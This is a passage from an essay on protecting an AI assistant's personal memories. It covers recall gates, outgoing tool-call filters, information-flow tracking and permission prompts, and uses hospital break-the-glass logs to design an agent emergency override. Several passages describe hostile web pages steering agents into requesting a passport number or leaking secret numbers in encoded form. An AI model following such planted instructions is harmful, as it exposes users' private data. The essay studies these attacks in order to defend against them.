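Some designers would leave reading unrestricted and control only what leaves in tool calls, and they have a good case. A model that reads about epilepsy and books a room with a shower has done what a thoughtful assistant would do, and the user suffers no harm unless the diagnosis reaches somebody else. A recall gate must predict what the agent will need, while a check on the finished call can use the actual recipient and wording. The gates described above led to fewer helpful answers in every test of messages and preferences. An outgoing check also covers details from the user's inbox, files and current conversation, which never pass through the memory store.

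Li and Xu (2026) develop this approach in *ToolMinimize*. In their example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, and the agent tries to send a weather service the cancer centre's full name and address. Sending these details would suggest a diagnosis to the service, but blocking the call would leave the user without a forecast. ToolMinimize changes the location to "New York, NY" and then sends the call.

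The software first looks for sensitive items in each field of the call, using text patterns, lists of sensitive institutions and some rules for inference. It then uses the tool's published description to decide which fields the tool needs. Finally, it deletes an item, makes it more general, replaces it with a harmless value or shortens it. Li and Xu measure the exposure in a call as

cost = Σ sensitivity × exposure × necessity,

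adding up all the sensitive items the software finds. Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. Necessity is 0 if the tool needs the field's contents and 1 if it does not. The weather call contains a health facility (4), a street address (3) and a postcode (3), all sent to an outside company, so it costs 10. After the rewrite it costs 0.

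Across 307 tool calls by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed rules lowered this measure by 81.2% to 92.0%. The median delay was 1.77 milliseconds. Every rewritten call still had a valid format and the fields marked as necessary, but the task could still fail. The researchers ran 20 tasks against simulated services, and 16 gave equivalent results. The other four involved maps, and the software had removed addresses that the maps needed.

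The fixed rules are weakest for messages. An email tool needs a body, so the rules treat the whole body as necessary and leave it unchanged. In the hotel example, they would let the assistant tell the manager about the dispute. Li and Xu add an optional check in which GPT-4o judges whether each item the software finds is essential to the task. On their test cases, this check removed the measured cost from all 21 email and message calls but took about 800 milliseconds per call.

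Both versions remove only what they detect. The patterns found only 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, and adding a language tool raised this to 73.9%. The software also missed details split across several fields. The reported reductions count only detected items, so they overstate how much private information the software stopped.

*Information-flow tracking* avoids the need to recognise sensitive text. The software labels each piece of information with where it may go, and anything computed from several pieces inherits all their restrictions, as summaries of memories should. If *R*(*m*) is the set of recipients allowed to receive memory *m*, then for an output made from memories *m*₁ to *m*ₖ,

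*R*(output) = *R*(*m*₁) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*m*ₖ),

and the software sends the output only to recipients in that set. A paraphrase carries the same restrictions as the original, because the label depends on the source and not on the wording. Surapani and colleagues describe two systems that apply this idea to agents. Fides tracks labels for secrecy and trustworthiness and enforces its policy by fixed rules. CaMeL works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone and runs them in its own interpreter, so text on a web page cannot change the steps.

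The formula shows why tracking conflicts with unrestricted reading. Suppose the room preferences may go only to hotels and the dispute only to the user's lawyer. Any part of a model's output may depend on anything in its context, so once the model has read both memories, the set of allowed recipients for anything it writes is empty, and the assistant cannot book the room. The software could assume the model ignored the dispute, but the guarantee would then rest on a guess. To finish the task without losing the guarantee, the software has to keep the dispute out of the model's context, which is what a recall gate does.

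Tracking is more useful for values that the model only has to pass on. The model could write a placeholder in the hotel's form, and the software could insert the passport number after checking the recipient, so the model would never read the number. This doesn't help with the epilepsy memory, because something has to read that memory and draw a conclusion from it to choose a room.

Rathee and colleagues also count information-flow tracking among the defences that "give up too much functionality to be adopted" in coding agents. Li and Xu object that labelling data only "private" or "public" treats an email address the same as a cancer diagnosis, though a designer could use more levels.

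Checks on outgoing calls have the most trouble catching information that leaks from context. Fairoze and colleagues found traces of memories in messages that never mentioned them, and got agents to send secret numbers in encoded form. ToolMinimize decodes some common encodings, but its threat model excludes instructions planted by attackers.

A memory can also cause harm without disclosing anything. Liu and Ding gave a model evidence that contradicted a claim in its memory. With no gate, the stored claim misled the model in 91.7% of cases, compared with zero when the model had no memories. Their gates, which often left the claim in the context, lowered the rate to between 82.3% and 85.0%. Changing the heading that explained how to use the memories made no significant difference. An outgoing filter could not catch these errors, because a wrong answer need not contain private information.

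In another experiment, they compared removing memories with instructing the model about them. On PersistBench's 200 questions about intrusion, they first kept the memories in the context, added notes on how each might influence the answer, and told the model not to adopt them. The model failed in 42.5% of cases. When they removed the memories with low influence scores and changed nothing else, failures fell to 25.0%.

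These results favour a gate on reading, followed by a check on outgoing calls. The check is necessary because the gate admits some sensitive memories for good reasons. The check could stop the assistant from copying the passport number into the hotel's free-text remarks, and only the check could remove the shower request from the confirmation sent to the manager.

### Asking the user

The software could avoid difficult judgements by asking the user before every read. But with five memories and two purposes, the hotel booking could require up to ten questions, and the user delegated the errand to save time. With the labels and the certificate, the only read the software might have to ask about is the passport number.

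Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmations lead people to approve mechanically or to choose a broad "remember my approval" option. Rathee and colleagues, citing earlier research, describe the same decline in scrutiny. They also describe a related problem, *privilege creep*, in which an agent's access grows because people grant permissions under time pressure and seldom withdraw them.

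These arguments are plausible, but they do not establish how often people approve a prompt without reading it. This rate probably depends on the product and how often it prompts them. A high approval rate would not show that people are approving without reading, since most requests from a well-designed agent deserve approval. A developer could learn more by occasionally showing volunteers a request they ought to refuse, such as one for a passport number to book a restaurant, and counting how many approve it.

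The content of a permission prompt matters as much as how often it appears. Surapani and colleagues argue that a bare "Allow this action?" reproduces the original problem, because the user cannot tell what authority the agent is borrowing. They want the prompt to show the operation, the recipient, the exact values, the kinds of data, the sources that influenced the request and the scope of the permission. They also want the user to be able to approve once, narrow the scope, edit the values or refuse.

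For the passport, such a prompt could state that the number and nationality are for the hotel's registration form, that the hotel will receive them, and that the permission covers this booking only. If the request came from a page offering member prices, the prompt would name that page, so the user could see that no registration was under way. The words "Allow Always" describe how long a permission lasts but not what it permits. In Robb's case, a useful prompt would have stated that Muse could send his address to a buyer and agree a visit without asking him again.

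Ordinary software must write these prompts from the certificate, the labels and the pending call, because a manipulated model could describe a harmful request as routine. The prompt should also appear before the memory enters the model's context. If it appears only when the agent is about to send an email, the user can stop the message, but the model has already read the memory.

Rathee and colleagues propose having a second language model, which they call a digital twin, answer most permission requests on the user's behalf. It learns the user's preferences from past instructions and approvals. It runs separately from the working agent and receives mostly text the user has authorised, so it is harder for a hostile web page to influence. When applied to personal memory, it could learn that a user gives passport numbers to hotels but never to comparison sites.

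Their security model assumes that the user makes safe decisions. If the user approved earlier requests without reading them, the twin would learn from those approvals and repeat them faster than a person could. The twin should therefore only narrow access, like a model that labels memories. The user should still decide whether to allow a new use of a sensitive memory, unless they can't respond, for example because they have just had a seizure.

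## How emergency overrides have been used in hospitals

When a user has just had a seizure, nobody can approve an agent's request for the name of their medication, so the gate needs an exception. Hospitals let staff open a closed record at once and justify it afterwards. This works only if staff rarely do it and give reasons that somebody can check. Logs from Norway, Portugal and Australia show how well hospitals met these conditions. Overuse is easier to detect in the logs than abuse, because an entry looks much the same whether a nurse opened the chart to treat the patient or out of curiosity.

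### Norway: an exception for ordinary work

Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report by Norway's national audit office on four large hospital trusts, describes three levels of access:

- Normal access opens a record automatically to staff whose role and unit involve them in the patient's current treatment.
- "Actualised" access opens the records of patients who are not yet admitted, are on another ward or have gone home. The employee must give a reason.
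- Emergency access also requires a reason but reaches every patient, in both physical and psychiatric care.

Actualised access is a general override for work that normal access does not cover. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to Norwegian patient records, lists the reasons that the widely used DIPS record system offers for using it. They include a call from the patient, a test result from another institution, teaching, research and finishing paperwork. Hardly any of the listed reasons involve an emergency.

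Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system and found that overrides were too frequent to count as exceptions. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021), reports that staff in the study opened about half of some 100,000 patients' records by authorising themselves, and that about 45% of users did so. The review also mentions 12,298 staff, but it is unclear whether that means everyone in the log or only those who used the override.

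Hystad reports figures from Røstad's doctoral research on eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, staff used the general override 54,096 times, or 17% of all accesses, and emergency access 67 times, or 0.07%. These percentages can't both be shares of the same total, since the first implies about 318,000 accesses and the second about 96,000.

The figures are consistent if the two counts are of patients and the 17% is a share of accesses. In that case, staff used the general override for 17% of accesses and for 54,096 of the 100,000 patients whose records they opened that month, or about half, as in the review. They used emergency access for 67 patients, or 0.07%.

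Almost all of this was overuse, meaning that staff used the emergency override for ordinary work. This does not necessarily mean they did anything wrong, because a patient's diagnosis may change several times, and each change can bring in a new department that the access rule did not cover.

Frequent use seems to have made staff less careful about the reasons they gave. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, the general override accounted for about 15% of all documents opened, according to a project that Hystad cites. A third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason from the list. In interviews with 17 staff who used the override a lot, about half found it irritating, and the other half said people get used to it.

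Riksrevisjonen, the national auditor, found similar weaknesses when it tested the systems in April and May 2014. Its auditors visited four departments in each trust and watched authorised staff open records. Staff said the preset reasons did not suit their work. The software in all four trusts also accepted any word or character as a reason, even a full stop. Riksrevisjonen concluded that the trusts had a poor basis for checking whether staff had needed access.

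Many staff did not know what access they had. In one Oslo department, a nurse could use the general override, but neither she nor the two levels of managers above her knew it. At the University Hospital of North Norway, one person's use of the general override opened the record for 24 hours to other staff, including people who had no part in the patient's care. An agent could repeat this mistake if an override changed a memory's label instead of releasing the memory for one task only.

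Norwegian guidance for the health sector, *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, requires organisations to document the justification for each emergency access and follow up every incident as a nonconformity, a departure from the normal rules. This is realistic for 67 cases a month, which would take one person less than a day at five minutes each. Handling 54,096 uses of the general override the same way would take about 4,500 hours, a month's full-time work for nearly thirty people.

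### Portugal: a warning before genetic reports

A Portuguese law of 2005 restricts who may read genetic information. To apply it, Hospital São João in Porto limited genetic reports to 11 doctors, in line with a decision by its ethics commission. In May 2009 it began warning any other doctor who tried to open a report that they had no authorisation, and describing the consequences of continuing. The doctor could turn back, or read the report after selecting or typing a reason. Every week the system emailed a summary to the superiors of the doctors concerned.

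*A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* (Farinha, Cruz-Correia et al.) examined the first 15 weeks of logs. Doctors tried to open genetic reports 471 times, and 385 of those attempts were by doctors outside the authorised group.

| Response to the warning | Attempts | Share | Different users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went ahead | 208 | 54% | 83 |
| Turned back | 177 | 46% | 98 |

Of the 177 who turned back, 156 clicked "no" and 21 closed the browser. Before the hospital introduced the warning, all 385 attempts would have succeeded. These results are the best evidence from the three countries that a warning can stop people from reading a record.

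But the warning probably prevented fewer than 177 reads. Only 130 different people outside the group tried to open a report, so 51 of them must have turned back at least once and gone ahead at least once. Some may have turned back from one patient's report and opened another's. Others may have returned to the same report soon after, since Farinha and colleagues note that users unfamiliar with the warning could mistake it for an error and try several times in a row.

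The comparison with the same weeks of 2008 is also less clear than it looks. The study reports that accesses fell from 21% to 14% of the number of genetic reports in the archive, and accesses by unauthorised doctors from 17% to 11%. But the 2009 percentages include attempts that ended at the warning. Unauthorised doctors completed about 186 reads in 2008 and 208 in 2009. The archive had tripled by then, so their completed reads per hundred archived reports fell from 17 to about 6. Much of that fall could be due to the growing number of old reports that nobody had reason to open.

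The logs do not show how many of the 208 reads were abuse. Doctors most often said they needed the information urgently, a reason Farinha and colleagues considered too vague. Another common choice was "I should belong to the group", a complaint about the rule that may well have been justified. In 32% of cases the doctor wrote a reason instead of choosing one. Only five of the 11 authorised doctors opened any genetic reports during the study, compared with 83 doctors outside that group.

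Such complaints help whoever maintains the rule. A second study of the hospital's override, *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013), used the logs to find security and usability problems quickly and without disturbing the users. An agent's developer could use its override log in the same way. If the agent repeatedly needs an override to read the shower note for hotel bookings, the note probably has the wrong label.

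### Australia: overriding restrictions that were not there

My Health Record is Australia's national online summary of patients' health information. It became an opt-out system in 2019, and nine in ten Australians now have a record. By default, any registered health organisation involved in a patient's care can open the record. Patients can set a code to restrict access to the whole record or to single documents. By June 2019, they had set a code on only 27,215 records, about 0.1% of the total, and restricted 3,862 documents.

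An emergency function overrides these restrictions. By law, organisations may use it only when there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, or to public health or safety. The Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation of the My Health Record System* (2019) found that monthly use rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, or about 0.1% of all accesses. The number of records also grew greatly in that period as the system became opt-out, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean staff became quicker to use the function.

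In only 8.2% of cases did the record have any restrictions to override. The auditors describe this as the share in which staff used the function "as intended", and it is easy to read the figure as the share that complied with the rules. But whether the override was necessary and whether it was lawful are separate questions:

| | Serious threat | No serious threat |
|---|---|---|
| Patient had set restrictions | The intended use | Opens what the patient had closed, without legal grounds |
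| Patient had set no restrictions | Lawful but unnecessary | Unnecessary and without legal grounds |

The 8.2% covers the whole top row, including any abuse, and the 91.8% covers the bottom row. A doctor who used the emergency function for an unconscious patient whose record had no restrictions would count among the 91.8%, although she had good grounds and saw only what ordinary access would have shown her. The auditors took the figure as a sign that staff needed more training, which fits this kind of mistake. A doctor who used the function to read an ex-partner's restricted record would count among the 8.2%.

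Overrides were still far from random. About 0.1% of all records have a restriction code, so staff who ignored restrictions when using the function would have found one in about 0.1% of the records they opened. The actual share was about eighty times as high. At the March rate, that is about 17 overrides of real restrictions a month nationwide.

The Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the My Health Record system, asked organisations to explain each use of the emergency override in writing. Some never replied, and some replies indicated a possible breach of the law. The Australian National Audit Office found that neither the agency nor the organisations had reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator. The agency had no procedure for acting on the replies, so nobody established how many uses were abuse, even though 205 a month were few enough to review individually.

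### Whether override rates depend on the ordinary rule

The three systems differ greatly in how many people can read a record without an override, and their override rates differ accordingly.

| System | Who can read without an override | Share of reads that used one |
|---|---|---|
| My Health Record, Australia | Any organisation treating the patient, unless the patient restricts access | About 0.1% |
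| Hospitals in central Norway | Staff involved in current treatment, by role and unit | About 17% |
| Genetic reports, Porto | 11 doctors | About 71% |

The Porto figure compares the 208 completed overrides with the 86 attempts by authorised doctors, assuming that all 86 succeeded. Staff seem to override a rule when it excludes people who need the record for their work. This explains the figures better than the idea that Norwegian staff are more careless than Australian staff, because the same Norwegian staff hardly ever used emergency access.

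The comparison is rough, though, because My Health Record supplements the records clinicians already keep, while the Norwegian systems hold the main record. Genetic reports are also unusually sensitive, and the Porto logs cover only the first weeks after a change. A proper test would change the rule and keep the staff and software the same.

Røstad's thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), draws on logs, workshops, observation and interviews, and concludes that access rules should follow the process of care. Norway's record standard already contained a version of this idea, called decision-based access. For example, if a surgeon registers a decision that a patient needs a check-up in a year, the doctor who carries out that check-up can open the record without an override. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a student thesis, simulated both role-based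 and decision-based access. It found that fully auditing overrides under role-based rules was not feasible at a large hospital, and that decision-based access would probably help.

Sørlandet, a hospital trust in southern Norway, introduced decision-based access in 2012. Hystad surveyed staff and system managers and found that extensive use of overrides was still necessary to keep patients safe. The software couldn't follow every employee's work, and staff complained that frequent overrides were cumbersome. In response, the trust gave staff wider ordinary access than it had planned.

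Giving staff wider normal access lowers the override rate without making the access rule fit better. St. Olavs hospital in Trondheim gave many groups of staff wide normal access. Riksrevisjonen found that physiotherapists, nutritionists and pharmacists in physical care could open psychiatric records there. The hospital recorded no emergency overrides because it did not use emergency access at all, but its patients had less protection than at a hospital that required an override for the same access.

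An access rule can also keep staff out of records they need while letting them open records they don't need. A nurse may be able to open the records of everyone on her own ward, including patients she never meets, but not those of a patient she is about to receive from another ward. In one survey that Hystad cites, 26.5% of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers said that missing access had prevented them from doing their work. In another, 51.9% of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital agreed at least partly that they could open records of patients for whom they had no responsibility.

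An agent's override rate is similarly ambiguous. A gate with the single purpose "helping the user" would never need an override, because it would let everything through. A reviewer should therefore consider the override rate together with what the ordinary rule already lets through. In the hotel booking example, few overrides would be a good sign if the dispute with the employer also stayed out of the agent's context.

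### Staff who read records without cause

Surveys indicate that abuse is fairly common. Of the 395 staff in the survey above, 17.6% admitted reading a patient's record at least once out of curiosity or for another reason they considered unprofessional. In the Oslo survey, the figure was 13.6%. At a Swedish university hospital, 40 of 41 interviewees said that colleagues read records without cause. These figures, also from Hystad, don't show how often it happens. People may also be reluctant to admit it, so the true shares could be higher.

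The surveys did not ask specifically about overrides, but cases that reached regulators and courts suggest that people seldom need one:

- In June 2023 HHS announced a $240,000 settlement with Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State. Twenty-three security guards in the emergency department had used their own logins to read the records of 419 people without a work-related reason. The investigation began after the hospital reported the breach.
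- In 2023 a medical secretary in the eye department of a hospital trust in Worcestershire, England, pleaded guilty after an investigation by the ICO. Over three months in 2019 she had opened the records of 156 people more than 1,800 times without needing to. A patient's complaint led to her discovery, and the court ordered her to pay £648.
- In *I v. Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues had read her record at the hospital where she both worked and received treatment. Staff could open the patient register freely, and the system kept too little information to establish who had done so. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Finland had failed to protect her privacy.

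In all three cases, ordinary access was enough. The guards and the secretary had working logins, and the Finnish hospital had no barrier for a colleague to override. An auditor who examined only emergency overrides would have found none of these people. Of the two proven cases of snooping, one was reported by the hospital involved and the other came to light because a patient noticed something wrong.

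Breach reports in Australia show a similar pattern. In the year to June 2018, the privacy regulator received 28 notifications about My Health Record, affecting 65 people. According to the Australian National Audit Office, 17 concerned patients whose Medicare records had been mixed up and nine concerned fraudulent Medicare claims. Of the other two, one involved unauthorised access connected with a fraud, and the other involved someone accidentally opening the wrong record. None was listed as misuse of the emergency function, although organisations may have failed to report such cases, as they did the following year.

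People can sometimes learn private information without opening a record. Riksrevisjonen found that staff in the trusts that used DIPS could see a list of every admission and outpatient visit a patient had had, including psychiatric ones, and could read referrals, which often contained diagnoses. An agent's memory store could have the same weakness if the gate protected the text of each memory but the software showed the model a list of titles such as "epilepsy medication".

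Staff can also act under somebody else's name. In three of the four Oslo departments the auditors tested, staff said employees had borrowed each other's logins. St. Olavs was the only trust that required a personal card as well as a password. Agents that share one set of credentials create the same problem.

For an agent, the equivalent of ordinary access is recalling a memory for a declared purpose that matches the memory's label. In the earlier example, a hostile page tricks the agent into requesting the passport number without using an override. The hospital cases suggest that such misuse deserves at least as much attention as the override.

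### What override screens cost clinicians

If staff can snoop with ordinary access, a hospital could put an override screen in front of more records. Some hospitals do this for the records of all their employees. *Myth or fact?* (Henry, 2025) sets out the American Medical Association's case for limiting these screens to the records of employees who ask for them.

HIPAA does not prescribe the screens, so hospitals can choose safeguards that interrupt doctors less, as long as they also check state law and the federal rules on drug and alcohol treatment records.

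The association also objects to the time the screens take, which adds up as an employee sees many clinicians over several years. Henry gives no measurements, so the total is uncertain, but the Norwegian figures give a rough idea of what it could be. If staff overrode access at least once for each of 54,096 patients in a month, and each screen took 15 seconds, the screens would take at least about 225 hours. That is only a minute or so each across thousands of employees, but the heaviest users would spend much longer, and some of the delays would come while a patient was waiting.

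A screen can also do harm by discouraging clinicians from reading a record they need. Hystad cites a study in which 25% of 206 hospital staff said access controls had led them to care for patients without first looking at their records, and 37% said they had put off work. The study could not establish which part of the controls was responsible, though staff complained about the time it took to log in.

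Knowing that a log exists can also keep staff from reading records they need. In the survey of 395 staff, 5.1% said they had at least once not read something they should have, because the system would record it. In the Oslo survey, 14.7% agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they needed professionally. A hospital that counted only the snooping its screens prevented would miss this drawback.

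The association accepts override screens in some situations. According to Henry, they can work well when records leave the health system, for instance when a doctor in an outside emergency department has to give a clinical reason before opening a restricted record. That doctor has no established relationship with the patient, so the reason for access isn't already clear. When a nurse works on the ward where a colleague is a patient, the reason is usually obvious, and typing it adds little.

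The strongest objection to screens on request is that employees must first realise they are at risk. The Finnish nurse began to suspect her colleagues only after she had been a patient for some time, and a request made then would have come too late. If few employees ask, a request may also suggest that the record contains something worth hiding. A hospital could reduce both problems by offering the choice when employees first register as patients, or by adding a screen automatically for certain diagnoses.

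The evidence from Porto and Rikshospitalet supports the association's view that hospitals should use screens sparingly. Doctors in Porto saw the warning only for genetic reports, and they turned back nearly half the time. At Rikshospitalet, where the general override was part of daily work, many of the heaviest users no longer thought about the reason they gave. The hospitals and records differ too much to prove that how often doctors saw the screens caused the difference, but the interviews support that explanation.

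Giving a reason for an override is much less of a burden for an agent than for a busy clinician, because software can fill in the field instantly and without frustration. But if the user must confirm each exception, they will bear the same burden as the clinicians.

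## Designing an emergency override for an agent

On the evening before the conference, the user in the hotel example has a seizure in the lobby and loses consciousness. A paramedic picks up the user's phone and asks the assistant what medication the user takes. The answer is in the store, and its label allows "medical care", but two other checks block its release. No authenticated message from the user asked for medical help, so the request has no certificate. The user mentioned the epilepsy in private, so the paramedic is outside the memory's audience. Normally the software would settle both points by asking the user, who cannot answer.

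A medical card on the phone's lock screen, which the owner fills in beforehand, is a simpler solution to part of this problem. It works without a network connection and needs no gate, because the owner has chosen to show it to anyone holding the phone. But cards go out of date. If the user told the assistant last week that a doctor had changed the dose, the card still shows the old one. Some people also won't put a diagnosis where a colleague can read it.

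An override would cover those cases. It can be narrower than a hospital's, because clinicians depend on the hospital record, while paramedics routinely treat strangers without seeing their medical history. A request should qualify only if waiting could seriously harm someone, the user cannot answer in time, and a stored memory could help. A hotel discount that expires while the user is asleep does not meet the first condition. A suspicious payment while the user is on a plane may be serious, but the assistant can freeze the bank card without reading any private memory.

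### Two models of an exception

Security systems guard against the risks of granting access but rarely account for the risks of refusing it, as Povey argued in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (1999). In *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (2010), Peisert and Bishop compare too little access to a denial of service for people trying to do their jobs.

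Povey sorts actions into three kinds: legitimate actions, which the system explicitly allows; dangerous actions, which it explicitly forbids; and questionable actions, which may be proper but need privileges the person doesn't normally have. In Povey's example, someone with a deadline arrives early, finds that the printer settings have changed, and can't reach the administrator. An ordinary system won't let them edit the settings. Under *optimistic access control*, the system allows and logs every action that isn't dangerous, and the administrator can undo it later.

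The optimistic model works if people mostly behave well, questionable actions are rare, and the administrator can repair any damage. To guarantee repair, Povey requires every permitted operation to come with a certified way of returning changed data to a valid state. Reading a memory satisfies this rule because it changes no data, but nobody can make the reader forget. Povey suggests that in health care it may be worth allowing actions first and repairing any damage later, which is plausible for a mistaken entry in a chart. For an agent, the model suits actions such as rearranging a booking, but not recall. The assumption of good behaviour also fails if a hostile web page can insert text into the agent's context.

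Ferreira (2010), in *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems*, keeps the ordinary refusal but adds a way past it. Role-based software normally answers a request with "grant" or "deny", and Ferreira adds "may break the glass". Let *B* record whether somebody has already broken the glass. The software's answer is then:

- grant, if a rule lets this role read the record, or lets it do so once the glass is broken and *B* is true
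- may break the glass, if *B* is false and a rule lets this role override
- deny, in all other cases

If the answer is "may break the glass", the application asks the person whether to go ahead. If they agree, the software sets *B* to true and carries out any attached duties, such as notifying a manager. It then reruns the original request, which now succeeds. *B* can return to false after 30 minutes, after a set number of accesses, or when an authorised person resets it. Ferreira tried manual resetting in a prototype that protected students' confidential records, but this proved too tedious, so the public version reset *B* automatically after a few seconds.

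A policy can limit *B* to one role, one record and one period, or it can let a single override open the record to others, just as breaking the glass on a hotel fire door lets others through. The second option would repeat the fault at the University Hospital of North Norway, so an agent's override should apply to one requester and one purpose, for a short time.

The answer "may break the glass" should go to an emergency screen controlled by ordinary software and, like a refusal, should not reach the model.

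### What counts as an emergency, and who decides

New York has detailed rules for its statewide health record network, in which clinicians normally need a patient's consent to look anything up. Healthix's *Privacy and Security Policies and Procedures* (2024), the rules of one organisation in the network, allow a practitioner or emergency medical technician to read records without consent on these conditions:

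- In their judgement, the patient needs immediate attention, and seeking consent would cause a delay that increases the risk to the patient's life or health.
- The records may be material to the emergency treatment.
- The patient has not refused consent to the organisation they work for.
- Once the software supports it, they attest to all this, and the software records the access.

Other authorised staff may use the override if a practitioner directs them to in each case, and they must record the practitioner's name. Rochester RHIO's *Key Document Update for RHIO Participants* announced that technicians may also use it outside the emergency room. HealtheConnections' *Break the Glass Emergency Access Frequently Asked Questions* limits the override to organisations that routinely manage emergencies. New York amended its regulations in 2024, but New York eHealth Collaborative's *Statewide Collaboration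 Process* (2025) keeps the existing privacy policies.

These rules can rely on a clinician's judgement because the network has identified the clinician. A phone in a foreign hotel can't check a paramedic's licence, and anyone who picks up a sleeping partner's phone can claim to be a paramedic. The software therefore needs other evidence, such as an emergency call from the phone, a fall detected by a smartwatch, or no response to a loud alarm. None of these is conclusive, but together they are harder to fake than a claim to be a paramedic. An email or web page that mentions an emergency should not count as evidence.

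The agent may open the emergency screen, but a person should decide whether to invoke the override. The agent is the worst choice for that decision, even though it would be the fastest. If the model could grant itself an exception, "emergency" would become one more purpose it could declare, and the one attackers would most want to exploit.

An override is needed only when the user can't answer, so the user has to choose the settings and name a contact beforehand. The contact, perhaps the user's sister, can talk to the paramedic and may notice if something sounds wrong. The user may keep secrets from her, so she should be able to approve the release without seeing the memory. The company that operates the assistant could staff a desk at all hours, but its staff don't know the user, and a persuasive caller could fool them. It is sensible to try the contact first and the operator second. If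 neither answers, the paramedic has only the medical card.

### What stays closed, and for how long

Once the emergency conditions are met, Healthix may share even sensitive records, such as those about HIV or mental health, unless the patient has refused. According to HealtheConnections' *New User Policy and Procedure Attestation* (2023), patients can consent, refuse even in an emergency, or, at organisations with override privileges, refuse except in an emergency. A single privacy switch would not distinguish between the two kinds of refusal, although someone who doesn't want a clinic browsing their history may still want an ambulance crew to see it.

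An agent could offer the same choice for each sensitive memory. During an override, the software would release a memory *m* to the paramedic *p* only if

medical care ∈ *A*\*(*m*), medical care ∉ *P*\*(*m*), *m* ∉ *K* and *V* ⊆ Aud(*m*) ∪ {*p*},

where *K* is the set of memories that the user has closed even in emergencies, and *V* is everyone who can see the answer. The override replaces the missing certificate and adds one person to the audience, but the labels still apply. Of the five memories in the hotel example, the paramedic would see only the epilepsy and its medication. The hospital can ask for the passport number later, and the software can call the sister without giving anyone her address.

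The software should display the memory as stored, so the model never has to read it and can't misstate the dose. A display is also more private than a spoken answer, which the colleague standing nearby could overhear.

New York requires emergency access to end when the emergency treatment does. In Patients Know Best's patient record service, access lasts until the professional next logs out, according to its guide for professionals, *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)*. That rule is easy to program, but the length of access depends on people's logout habits. A phone can't tell when treatment is over, so its override could expire after 30 minutes or when the user unlocks the phone, whichever comes first.

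### Telling the user

If staff use the override during an emergency room visit in New York, the patient must receive notice within ten days of discharge, with instructions for requesting the audit log. Healthix lets hospitals instead tell all emergency patients that someone may have used it, which is much less informative because patients must request the log to find out. Addiction programmes receive more detail when someone uses the override to open their records, including who did so, when, and the nature of the emergency.

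Patients Know Best emails registered patients about each emergency access, and they can see it in their access log. The organisation's privacy officer also receives a report.

An agent does not need to wait ten days to give notice, and an immediate notice can stop a false claim. Before releasing anything, the phone could sound an alarm for 30 seconds and show a button to refuse the request. If a partner tried to read the store while the user was asleep, the alarm would probably wake the user. The delay matters in an emergency, but the paramedic can treat the patient in the meantime. The software should also notify the user's other devices and keep a record that whoever holds the phone cannot delete. The notice to the contact should not include the contents of the memory.

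### Limiting what an override releases, or who can use it

*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) proposes an override that releases only records relevant to the emergency. A clinician logs in, and medical devices capture the patient's vital signs and an identifying biometric. Fixed rules map the vital signs to one or more emergency states, such as hypoxia (a lack of oxygen), and a fixed table links each state to relevant kinds of record. An outside authority then signs a token naming the clinician, the patient, the kinds of record and a time limit, and the record system releases only what the token covers.

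A simulation covered six emergencies using invented records. Out of 500 records, the system released as few as 35 (for low blood sugar) and as many as 110 (for trauma), withholding 78% to 93%. Out of 1,000 records, it withheld 85.4% to 95.5%.

The case for this design is that a false or mistaken emergency exposes little, and a reviewer can test the rules before anyone needs them. Muslim and Grégoire conclude that the design keeps the essential records available, but they measured only how much it released. By that measure, a system that released nothing would score best. The six emergencies also did not include a seizure. Someone who has just had one may have nearly normal vital signs, so the rules might not detect an emergency.

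The design also ignores the patient's consent settings so that an outdated refusal cannot block urgent care. That concern is reasonable if patients never considered emergencies when they refused. New York's approach is better for an agent that has asked the user specifically about emergencies, because the user has already decided.

In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, He and Yu (2026) give agents no access to the emergency override. Their broker is software that sits between AI agents and a company's cloud systems and carries out only changes that have a valid certificate. Agents hold no credentials for making changes directly. In an emergency, a human operator signs a request, and the broker checks the signature and the emergency policy. Every override raises an alert and leaves a permanent log entry.

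This design is strong because a hostile page cannot trick an agent into using a key it doesn't have. He and Yu developed it for infrastructure changes, which engineers can sometimes reverse. The argument is even stronger for reading memories, which cannot be undone.

The broker blocked every improper request in tests of nine kinds of attack and fault, with 1,000 cases of each, but these tests covered only the agents' ordinary path, not the override. The people who hold the key could also misuse it, and He and Yu list administrators among those who might attempt a malicious override. A person must be reachable to sign, and no signature can arrive if the phone has no connection, which is another reason to keep a medical card on the phone.

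A developer can keep the key away from the agent and use the "medical care" label to limit what the key opens. Watch readings could support a request, but normal readings should not block a release the contact has approved.

### When the number of overrides should raise an alarm

Some developers will still let the agent invoke the override, or let users tap through it. They need to watch for overuse, which they can do by comparing the number of override reads with the number of real emergencies. Suppose a gate handles 2,000 reads a week for a group of users who have at most one real emergency a week, and 30 of those reads use the override. That is only 1.5% of the total, far below the rate for the general override in Norwegian hospitals. But even if one emergency accounted for five reads, at least 25 of the 30 had another cause. Either the ordinary labels are wrong or someone is misusing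 the override.

The alarm should count claimed emergencies and not reads, because one emergency can require several reads. If real emergencies average one a week and occur independently, the probability of exactly *k* in a week is

*e*⁻¹ / *k*!

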